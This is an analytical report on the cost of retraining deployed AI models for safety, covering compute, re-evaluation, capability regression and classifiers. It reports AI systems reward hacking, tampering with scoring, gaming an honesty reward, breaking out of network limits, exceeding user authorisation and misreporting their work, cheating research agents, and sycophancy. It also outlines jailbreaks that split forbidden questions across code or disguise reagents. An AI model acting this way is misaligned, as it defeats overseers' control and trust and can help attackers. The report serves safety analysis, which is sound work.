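The shallowest change is a narrow fine-tune, a short post-training update on some hundreds or thousands of examples. It works best on faults that the developer can describe and measure, such as giving way to a known type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals) or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. The computing costs almost nothing. If a model cost $400m to train on ten trillion tokens, one pass over 2,400 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $100 at the same rate. Even if overheads multiplied that by a thousand, the bill would be about $100,000. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so a new style of attack may still reach it.

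In a full post-training round, the developer returns to the pretrained model, or to an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and repeats the reinforcement learning with better tasks and scoring. This is needed when the fault is a habit that appears across many kinds of work. Each reinforcement learning task has a program that scores the result, and developers call the pair an environment. A model that learns to score well without doing the task is reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. A developer whose model picked up such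 habits would have to repair the environments as well as the model, or the next round would teach the same habits again.

Continued pretraining resumes training the existing weights to predict the next token, using new text. It can correct or add knowledge, and it may make dangerous knowledge harder to access, but it has no step that deletes what the model has already learned. The compute required grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so training on 5% as many tokens as the original pretraining would take about 5% as much compute. The developer must then repeat much of the post-training, because further training on documents weakens the model's behaviour as an assistant.

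Only a new pretraining run lets the developer leave the dangerous text out from the start, but the developer then has to redo all of the post-training.

| Depth | Problems it can fix | Work to repeat afterwards | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tune | A known fault with its own test | Tests for that fault, plus a broad check of safety and ability | Hours to days |
| Full post-training round | Habits that appear across many tasks, such as cheating or exceeding instructions | All safety evaluations, red-teaming, a new or revised system card and a staged release | Weeks to a few months |
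| Continued pretraining | Missing or misleading knowledge, and dangerous knowledge only weakly | Much of the post-training, then the same tests and release steps | Weeks, plus post-training |
| New pretraining run | Dangerous knowledge and other faults that come from the training text | All post-training, then the same tests and release steps | Three to six months, plus post-training |

A system card is the document where a developer reports a model's test results. The times in the first three rows are rough judgements, because developers seldom publish them. The last row is based on an outside estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025.

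### The computing bill

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending on AI, based that estimate on the size of the computer cluster, the length of the run and the rental price of the chips. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the middle values gives about $400m. The three low values give $130m and the three high values give $1.2bn, though all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

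For most other models, outsiders know more about the amount of arithmetic than about the cluster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert arithmetic into money as follows:

cost = *F* / (*P* × *u* × 3,600) × *r*

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *P* is a chip's peak number of operations per second, *u* is the share of that peak the run achieves, and *r* is the rent per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If *F* is 2 × 10²⁵, *P* is about 10¹⁵, *u* is 25% and *r* is $2, the run costs about $45m.

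The cost of post-training is harder to estimate. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much arithmetic as pretraining the underlying model. That range understates the possible cost, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips inefficiently. If utilisation is 10% instead of 25%, a stage with 30% as much arithmetic as pretraining takes 75% as much chip time, or about $34m on top of GPT-4o's $45m. Denain and Wu give inconsistent ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range would make the same training about three times as expensive.

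Reinforcement learning has probably taken a growing share of training compute since then. OpenAI now plans reinforcement learning runs large enough that it announces when it postpones one. But no developer publishes the share, so a full post-training round on a 2026 model could use a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining or close to the same amount.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the final training run of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5 or any other closed model of 2026. Extrapolating from older models is risky. OpenAI had increased training computing about a hundredfold with each generation, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50bn on computing in 2026. In 2024, the final runs for OpenAI's released models took roughly 7% of its computing budget. At that share, a whole year's final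 runs would cost about $3.5bn in 2026, but serving customers may well take more of the budget now. A developer applying the test would have to disclose its own figure.

### Research the developer does not have to repeat

A final training run costs much less than developing a model. OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of it to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu also checked two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, or around $30m a year at each.

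These percentages are approximate. The OpenAI figure relies on investor documents that reporters saw, which included projections for the last quarter. It also relies on Epoch AI's assumption that the company spread its research computing costs over two years in its accounts. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, one of which could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5m to $51m. Even so, final runs were the smaller part at all three companies.

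The difference matters for a safety retraining because the developer already has a recipe that works. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce a model for a fraction of the original cost, and the developer is in an even better position. It could claim the cost of running the recipe again and of any experiments needed to adapt it, but not the cost of the original research.

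Data filtering is a cheap measure that still depends on an expensive training run. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) proposes removing dangerous material from the pretraining text of models with public weights, so that the protection survives tampering. A filter reads each document once and decides whether to keep it. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (each of the numbers in its weights) for every token, while reading takes about two. A filter a thousandth of the model's size would therefore do about 1/3,000 of the arithmetic. For a model that cost $400m to train, that would cost about $130,000 at the same price per operation.

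Filtering has no effect on a model that has already been trained on the text. The developer in the nerve-agent case would have to pay for the filter, the $400m run, the post-training and several months of work before users got any benefit. If it were about to start a new run anyway, only the filter and the checks on it would be extra costs. A user could still get around the filter by pasting the missing chemistry into a prompt.

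### Testing the new weights

Retraining can undo earlier safety results and may also remove useful abilities, so the developer has to repeat its tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's work before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having critical cyber capability. OpenAI retried the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, started new rounds of red-teaming, and planned to give a small group of testers the model's advanced cyber abilities before expanding access. It published a system card at launch.

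The results show why this work is worth paying for. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both results may be right. A developer that ran only the first set would have overestimated how much its training had fixed.

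Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks and saw kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It suspended access and used those failures to build new evaluations. Anthropic also added tests after its models broke into real computer systems during cyber evaluations. Its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment that severe, and the new tests include a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

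No developer publishes what re-evaluation costs, but the timetable for OpenAI's Astra model gives a rough idea of how long it takes. OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capability and announced on 1 September that its safeguards were good enough for release. Those 25 days included work on safeguards as well as testing. Re-evaluating a narrow fine-tune should take less time, since most of the tests already exist, but it would still take longer than the training.

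The developer should also allow for the chance that the new weights fail. If each attempt costs the same and has an independent one-in-two chance of passing, the developer should expect to pay for two attempts on average. An inspector would want evidence for those odds, because a developer that wanted to avoid retraining could easily exaggerate the chance of failure.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

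Developers accepted several delays for safety in 2026. All of them affected training or unreleased models, so they are only indirect evidence about retraining a model already in service.

The smallest delay provides the closest thing to a measured cost of retraining. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, had begun addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the environments and resumed, losing three days of training. On a cluster the size of GPT-4.5's, at $2 per chip-hour, three days would cost between $6m and $14m. The fix cost this little because Anthropic caught the habit early. If the fault had surfaced four months after release, the company might have had to repeat much more of the training.

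Repairing the source of such faults took longer. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that checked them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to training only after repairs. A thorough repair can therefore take about a month, but the freeze may not have delayed any model by that long, since Anthropic does not say that training itself stopped. Around the same time, in a separate security effort, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Under HSE's rules, the cost of such a move is the value of the product work those engineers gave up.

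Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after the break-ins. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

OpenAI's pause in August came after its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It says that strengthening its research systems brought "great cost and delays", but gives no figure.

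If 40,000 to 100,000 chips had stood idle for those two weeks, the rent would have come to between $27m and $67m. OpenAI's clusters are probably larger now, which would raise the cost, but the company could offset some of that by using the chips for other work. The effect on Astra's release is also unclear. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay the model but that its release date was unknown. Astra began to reach customers in early September, but nobody outside the company can work out how late that was without knowing the original date.

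The new safeguards also make later training more expensive. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning with tools on its most capable models, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference computing being monitored. If a safety retraining needed $100m of monitored inference, the monitoring would add about $20m, which the developer could count as a cost of retraining safely.

Another pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the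 pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI spent the time securing the places where it trains models, which it would have had to do whether or not any released model needed retraining.

Its existing models stayed on sale throughout these pauses. A developer retraining a deployed model can likewise keep serving the old weights, so it does not have to count all its sales during retraining as lost. The cost of the time taken comes mainly from delaying whatever its chips and engineers would otherwise have produced, and much of that cost may count only as interest.

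### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of faults in the model itself. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

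The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A narrow fine-tune therefore looks doubtful as a remedy, because training the model to stop and ask more often could bring the laziness back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI has not announced how extensive the retraining will be or how long it will take.

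The case shows that a developer will give up a planned launch over a fault that it could not train away in time. It shows much less about how much money a developer will sacrifice. GPT-6 Astra remained available, so OpenAI lost only the extra income that a better model would have earned, and nobody outside the company knows how much that was. If the faulty model were already in service, customers would depend on it, and withdrawing it would cost the developer the income that OpenAI kept.

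### Whether automation is lowering the price

Researchers' time is a large part of the cost of a shallow fix, because somebody has to propose a method, train the model, check the result and try again. AI agents can now do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that, with little human help, reduced failures such as sycophancy and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the use of agents on ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking.

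They set five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it. The score for each safety benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

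(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, and that mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

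For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human participants closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The participants could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result benefited from luck in the scoring because it was the best of about 150 attempts.

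The price is low even after allowing for that. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours. Training 150 candidates for half an hour each would add about $225 at $3 per chip-hour. The total is just under $1,200, excluding scoring and oversight. One of the human researchers would earn about the same in eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a developer's real problem, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set contained only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. The comparison favours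 the agent, because it had optimised its data against that same audit. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning, nor did they measure any faults outside the ten.

The agents also needed supervision. Out of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could also contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. The danger is greatest where success is hard to judge. A benchmark reduces the danger for known faults, but only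 to the extent that it measures them well.

The nerve-agent fault is a fairly good candidate for automation because the red team can turn its attack into a test. One test would not be enough, since Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised against a single benchmark produced fixes that did not generalise. The developer would need several styles of attack, another that the agents never saw, and chemists to judge whether the answers were harmless. The chemists would probably cost far more than the agents. Faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's may appear only after days of independent work, so each trial could take days instead of half an hour, and trying 150 methods would no longer be cheap.

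## Capability regression as a cost of retraining

Capability regression is an unwanted loss of useful ability or reliability after retraining. A developer can fix a fault for less than $100,000 and still lose money if retraining makes the model worse at the work customers pay for. In the nerve-agent case, the model would regress if it became worse at algebra or refused to explain how a pesticide works, but not if it lost the ability to turn innocent-looking fragments into a weapon recipe, because the developer wants to remove that ability.

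Retraining can harm a customer even when the model loses no ability. Suppose a hospital has spent months wording its instructions so that the model returns test results in a fixed format that other software can read. The retrained model handles medical questions as well as before but adds a polite opening sentence, and the software stops working.

*SAVeR²* (2026), a study of reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer), defines the loss of reasoning ability as follows:

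Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards and *J* for performance on reasoning tasks. When Δ is negative, researchers call the drop the safety tax. Its size depends on which tests the developer chooses. The score on a science exam that includes chemistry may combine the intended loss with unintended ones, and an average score will not show the hospital's problem. The developer therefore has to test the dangerous ability separately from everything it wants to keep, and try the new weights on the work customers do.

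### How retraining damages other abilities

A model has no separate compartment for chemistry, and the same weights contribute to answers on very different subjects. At each training step, the algorithm moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces the error on the safety examples. Call that error *L*ₛ, the error on some other skill such as coding *L*ₒ, and the size of the step η. To a first approximation, one step changes the coding error by

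Δ*L*ₒ ≈ −η (∇*L*ₒ · ∇*L*ₛ)

Each ∇ is the direction in which that error rises fastest. Safety training improves coding when the two directions roughly agree and worsens it when they oppose each other. The developer doesn't see the decline during training because the safety examples contain no code. Over many steps the model can lose part of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the loss of general ability in safety training as a case of it.

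The developer can protect coding ability by adding coding tasks to the training, but must then decide how much weight to give coding and each of its other objectives. Reinforcement learning combines scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities into a single reward, so giving one score more weight reduces the influence of the others. The trade-off that OpenAI described in GPT-6.1 Astra, between persistence and staying within limits, looks like such a conflict.

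Safety examples can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. If every example that mentions a toxin ends in a refusal, the model can score perfectly by refusing all questions about toxins, including a pharmacist's. Developers can reduce this over-refusal by adding harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. Safety training need not cause much over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

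### The safety tax in reasoning models

The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. In one version, DirectRefusal, each harmful question came with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. The other version used longer reasoning from an existing dataset, SafeChain. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal, then tried a variant in which the model first rewrote the examples in its own words.

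| Study | Model and safety data | Average reasoning score, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4% → 32.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, longer reasoning | 63.4% → 56.3% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8% → 18.5% | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals rewritten by the model | 57.8% → 48.7% | 55.1% → 1.9% |

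The two teams used different sets of reasoning tests, so their averages are not directly comparable. Training the larger model, s1.1-32B, on short refusals took ten minutes on eight chips, or about $4 of computing at $3 per chip-hour. It almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the reasoning score, to below the 40.8% of the ordinary model that s1.1-32B was built from. The training therefore erased everything the model had gained on these tests from learning to reason.

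Safety retraining sometimes reduces a model's capability without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on the SafeChain examples, its score in graduate-level science fell by eight points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xie and colleagues blame the loss of reasoning on a mismatch between the model's own writing style and that of the safety examples, which were written by people or other models. In their experiments, models that shifted further from the original lost more reasoning ability. However, rewriting the short refusals raised the rate of unsafe answers on a jailbreak test from 1.2% to 8.8%. With two other safety datasets, the rewritten examples did as well as the originals on that test or better. The team also found that as few as ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could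 already recognise harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, put the damage down to how freely the training changes the weights. Ordinary training on short refusals had altered most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model in some 40 to 100 independent directions, although earlier research suggested that refusing needs only one or a few. They therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's original weights *W* and trains a small correction:

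*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank *r* limits the number of independent directions in which the layer can change. With *r* = 1, three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with ordinary training and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. The smallest model improved a little, and the largest lost some coding ability.

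The two explanations are compatible, since examples in a foreign style may well push the weights in more directions. LoRA's success makes it hard to accept the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), under which safety training "will inevitably" sacrifice general performance. But LoRA did not help when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on a model trained only to follow instructions. They also left jailbreaks out of their tests, because resisting them typically takes defences beyond this sort of training. Their results therefore don't cover the red team's nerve-agent attack, which is a jailbreak.

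Claims that retraining causes little or no capability loss also need scrutiny. Chen and colleagues used agents to repair ten faults automatically, and rejected a repair only if the retrained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. On a 500-question test with scores near 70%, a model could lose about seven percentage points without the repair being rejected.

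These experiments are a poor guide to how much capability a frontier model would lose, because the models were small and most were trained only on safety data, whereas a large developer would mix in other tasks. The experiments do show that the loss depends heavily on the training method. A developer may count only the losses that a safety measure requires, so if it could preserve its model's reasoning with LoRA or better data, it cannot count the damage from cruder training against the measure.

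### Updates that break working products

Average scores can rise while some customers get worse results. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calculates the negative flip rate, which is the share of questions the old version answered correctly that the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old model handles 900 of a customer's 1,000 routine requests correctly and the new one handles 920. If the new model fixed 60 failures and introduced 40, the negative flip rate is 40 in 900, or 4.4%, even though the model handles more requests correctly overall.

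*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) measured such losses in updates to commercial models. Even where the average score improved, the updated models did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of test items. In the latest update it examined, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under loose marking, which generally overlooks slips such as an extra opening line. Such slips would stop the hospital's software, though a person reading the answers would hardly notice them.

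Improving a model can also cause regressions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, so older prompts could give unexpected results, and it told users to adjust them. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, adds that a newer model may apply safety constraints more aggressively, and recommends rechecking every prompt after a change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models as judges of search results, found that reverting to the old version after a successful upgrade could cause far more regressions than the upgrade had.

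Developers can soften these shocks by keeping the old version available while customers adapt. They can't do this freely after a safety retraining, because the old version still poses the risk that the retraining was meant to reduce.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model deployed in ChatGPT, worse, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. These changes made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

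Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together unintentionally weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the update.

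The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old model back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday 29 April. The faulty version was therefore in service for up to five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

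Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

The update was not a safety measure, so the episode provides little evidence about the safety tax. It does show that a routine post-training update can pass a large company's checks and still do harm. Rolling back would also be less attractive after a safety retraining. OpenAI could return to the previous GPT-4o because that version was acceptable, but a developer that withdrew a faulty nerve-agent fix would restore the original nerve-agent fault.

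### Putting a price on regression

A lasting drop in usefulness resembles HSE's example of a guard that makes a machine less efficient, so the developer may count the profit it loses as a direct result. A rough estimate is

lost profit = annual profit from the model × share lost × remaining service life in years

If a model makes $2bn in profit a year, has one year left and loses 1% of its profit after retraining, the regression costs $20m, or 200 times as much as a $100,000 fine-tune. With a disproportion factor of 10 and an attack that would kill 1,000 people, retraining would be compulsory on the cost of the fine-tune alone if it lowered the chance of the attack by at least 1 in 230,000. Including the regression raises that threshold to about 1 in 1,200. The argument over shallow retraining will therefore mostly be about regression, and the developer will have to produce evidence for the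 1% loss.

Once the new weights have passed their safety checks, the developer could estimate the cost of a capability regression by offering them to a small share of users and comparing how many leave with how many leave among users of the old model. Test scores will not give this figure, because customers may stay after a three-point drop in mathematics but leave because the model adds an opening sentence to its answers. The developer should subtract losses that it could have prevented by warning customers and helping them adjust their prompts.

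The hospital's cost of repairing its software counts toward the developer's sacrifice only to the extent that it causes the developer to lose the hospital as a customer. The hospital would have had to do some of that work anyway because, according to *AI Assurance*, providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, and customers then have to check their prompts against a new model.

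### When retraining creates a new danger

Regression can also hurt people. If it adds risk from the same hazard that retraining is meant to reduce, that risk is subtracted from the benefit of retraining. For example, a model that has learned to refuse every question about nerve agents would refuse a doctor who is treating a patient poisoned by one.

When a safety measure creates a different hazard, that hazard needs its own controls. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, which catch falling objects before they hit passers-by. Workers can fall while putting up the fans, so the company must make that task as safe as is reasonably practicable. It should leave the fans out only if the risk to workers, once properly controlled, is still greater than the risk to passers-by. HSE compares the two risks directly and doesn't mention a disproportion factor.

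If a first attempt at retraining makes a model worse at something sensitive, the AI developer must therefore try to fix the new problem before rejecting retraining on that ground. In testing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt in its own chat service, and left fixing the weights to future releases. A developer could reasonably add the cost of such a control to the cost of retraining.

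Retraining can still cause more deaths than it prevents when a model has many users. Suppose a safety update cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, which saves one life a year on average. If the update also made the model's answers to people in crisis slightly worse, and one more person died each year for every 100 million users, there would be five more deaths a year among 500 million users. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, which narrows the gap. But the developer should at least hold back the update until it has tested how the updated model handles those conversations.

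### Whether losing the dangerous ability is a cost

A developer might argue that the intended loss of capability should also count as a cost. HSE states no exception for dangerous output in its rule on lost productivity. Chemists pay for a model that knows about toxic compounds, and some will cancel if retraining removes that knowledge.

The argument fails for income from people who want to make weapons. Developers forbid that use, so they lose no legitimate output when it ends. Counting the income would also be absurd, because the more money a danger made, the harder it would be to justify removing it. GPT-4o is a milder case. Users who tried its sycophantic update seemed to like it, so a developer that trains flattery out of a model may lose customers because the measure worked. An inspector would have good reason to give that loss little weight.

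The argument is much better for a laboratory that studies antidotes. If the laboratory cancels because the model can no longer help with nerve agents, the developer loses profit from a lawful customer. It can count that profit as a cost, minus whatever it could keep by leaving the ability available to vetted users, but not the value of the antidotes. However, if slower research would lead to more deaths from poisoning, that is an added risk from the same hazard, and it reduces the benefit of retraining.

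### Coding skill and the essence of the business

Finding weaknesses in software is the dangerous skill that is hardest to separate from the product, because a programmer who can spot a bug can often see how an attacker would use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company chose not to train the model on cyber tasks, but that it still improved substantially at them as its general capabilities improved. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 triggered a flaw in 79.4% of targets, compared with 38.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 80% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as the stronger cyber model.

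Turning a flaw into a working attack looks more separable from general capability, though only partly at best. In the same test, Opus 5 built complete attacks on 4 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. Given known flaws in Firefox, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. But Opus 4.8 had succeeded in only 8.8%, so this skill also rose steeply without cyber training. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested early versions of Opus 5, judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly secured company networks.

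While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to reduce cyber abilities more than others, and the finished model was still better at software engineering than Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but a new model's general progress could hide damage that the same training would do to a model already in service.

A developer whose customers mainly want code could appeal to HSE's allowance for designs essential to a business. The relevant part covers the details of a design, since nobody is asking the developer to close. Under it, HSE may have to accept "intrinsically more dangerous components" if only these will provide the essential product.

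Lost capability is a persuasive argument against retraining a model not to find bugs in source code, because a model that could not recognise insecure code would be a poor programmer and would leave more holes for attackers. The argument is weak for writing working attacks, because most customers can build and repair software without them. Anthropic drew a similar line with classifiers. They allow Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but block it from writing exploits and from searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where attackers more often look.

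A successful appeal to essential purpose would only protect the ability from removal, and the developer would still have to add external safeguards. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses can achieve their essential purpose in several ways. To resist retraining on this ground, a developer should have to show that it tried to train out the model's ability to write exploits and that its ordinary coding got worse. Otherwise, the developer could describe its business so narrowly that every dangerous skill became essential.

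## What classifiers cost in computing and delay

Adding a classifier does not change the model's weights, so it cannot make the model worse at algebra or change the format of a hospital's test results. Fine-tuning costs about the same however many people use the model, but a classifier has to run whenever anyone uses it, so its cost rises with traffic and continues until the developer withdraws the model.

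### How a classifier reads a conversation

Most safety classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the model they guard, trained to produce a danger score instead of a reply. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), paired an input classifier that reads the whole prompt with an output classifier that revises its score after every token of the answer. If either score crosses a threshold, the service refuses the prompt or cuts off the answer. Anthropic trained both classifiers on conversations that other models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it called a constitution.

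Attackers exploited the gap between the input and output classifiers. They split a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code and asked the model to reassemble it, so the input classifier saw only code. They also had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which looked harmless to an output classifier that could not see the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The red team's piecemeal nerve-agent attack resembles those this design was meant to catch.

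The exchange classifier needed more computing because it used a larger model to read the answers. A cascade reduces the computing by screening every exchange with a lightweight check and passing only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

The cheapest first check is a probe. As a model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

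score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

In this formula, *a* is the activations, *w* and *b* are values the probe has learned, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging over recent tokens stops a single odd word from setting off an alarm. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations. The guarded model needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation.

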